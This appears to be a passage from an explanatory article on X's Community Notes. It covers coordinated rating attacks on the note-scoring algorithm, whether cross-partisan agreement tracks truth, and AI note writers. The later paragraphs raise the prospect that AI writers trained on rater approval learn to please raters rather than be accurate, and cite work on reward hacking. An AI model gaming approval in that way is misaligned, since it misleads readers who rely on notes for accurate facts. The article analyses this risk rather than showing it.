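The closest thing to a reply is *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by Stanford researchers and members of X's team. It studies the opposite attack, in which a group promotes a weak note. The group's accounts first build rating histories that place them on different sides, then all rate the target note as helpful, so the model counts their ratings as agreement between opponents. Using real ratings up to January 2025, Selvam and colleagues calculated that fewer than ten added ratings could lift up to 10.7% of lower-scoring notes above the threshold.

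That estimate covers only the core model. X also looks for groups of accounts that rate together and temporarily holds back newly successful notes to gather more ratings. Selvam and colleagues say X has since deployed further protections against this kind of false consensus.

Protecting against one attack can make the other easier. Laprevotte found that, under X's existing rules, one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted, while five accounts could promote only 4.0%. This is probably partly because the pull towards zero makes it hard to raise the score of a note with few ratings. Laprevotte proposes that X also publish notes whose ratings are at least as strong as those of five notes it has already published. This would cut suppression by one account to 5.6% but raise promotion by five accounts to 17.7%.

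### Agreement and truth

The score measures whether people with different viewpoints find a note helpful. This is good evidence that the note is true when those people can recognise a true note, but not when both sides share a mistake. If most people on the left and the right believed the same medical myth, they would reject an accurate correction, and the filter would penalise the few who had supported it.

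Oracle labels would solve this, but Goyal and colleagues point out that anyone assigning them would face criticism from one or both political camps. X has a partial check on the people who choose to rate, because it sometimes asks users to rate notes selected at random. Laprevotte reports that, excluding "somewhat helpful" ratings, 90.8% of these ratings were favourable for notes that X had published. This shows that approval is not confined to keen volunteers, but the ratings still measure only approval.

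Some older notes have been checked directly for accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 97% of the notes examined on Covid-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. That study came out before AI writers joined, and authoritative sources on vaccines are plentiful.

AI writers have a stronger incentive to please raters, because approval directly affects what they write. X trained one of the Community Writer's two writing models on what people had previously found helpful. ClaimOpinion then picks each model's most promising draft, and another model rejects drafts that seem unlikely to reach helpful status. Only one of the filters Miller and colleagues describe focuses on evidence. It compares posts that contain images or video with screenshots of the note's sources. People may be harder to fool than the model judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, but few volunteers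 will check every source.

The available evidence does not show that this has happened on X. Li and Bakker found that their AI writer's sources had a better record of factual reporting than human writers' sources (an average of 3.48 compared with 3.21 on a five-point scale). Raters who criticised a note were less likely to call it biased if the AI had written it (15.4% compared with 22.3%), but about as likely to call it incorrect (24.0% compared with 22.6%, a difference that could be due to chance). The AI notes' clearest advantages were therefore in tone and sourcing, which raters can judge more easily than truth.

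Raters also reject true notes. Their most common complaint about AI notes in the R Street data was that the note wasn't needed. One AI note was correct that a public figure was at a conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there. An AI writer that learns from such rejections may write more useful notes without becoming more accurate.

Raters' comments can give an AI writer more information than their scores. In February 2026, X introduced notes that an AI drafts and then revises using raters' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, and rarely adopted subjective opinions about whether a post deserved a note. Suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim improved its score the most, which suggests that raters reward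 better facts. However, these notes reached helpful status less often than those written by people or AI alone, partly because too few people took part.

Neither Miller and colleagues nor Li and Bakker had experts check the AI notes, so it is unclear whether learning from ratings makes the notes more or less accurate. Their accuracy matters more as a few writers produce a larger share of the notes. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts were writing 5% to 10% of visible notes each day, and by May 2026 the news site Indicator found that eight AI contributors were writing 50.3%. If those writers shared a political slant, raters on the other side would probably block many of their notes, but a factual error that appealed equally to both sides would pass.
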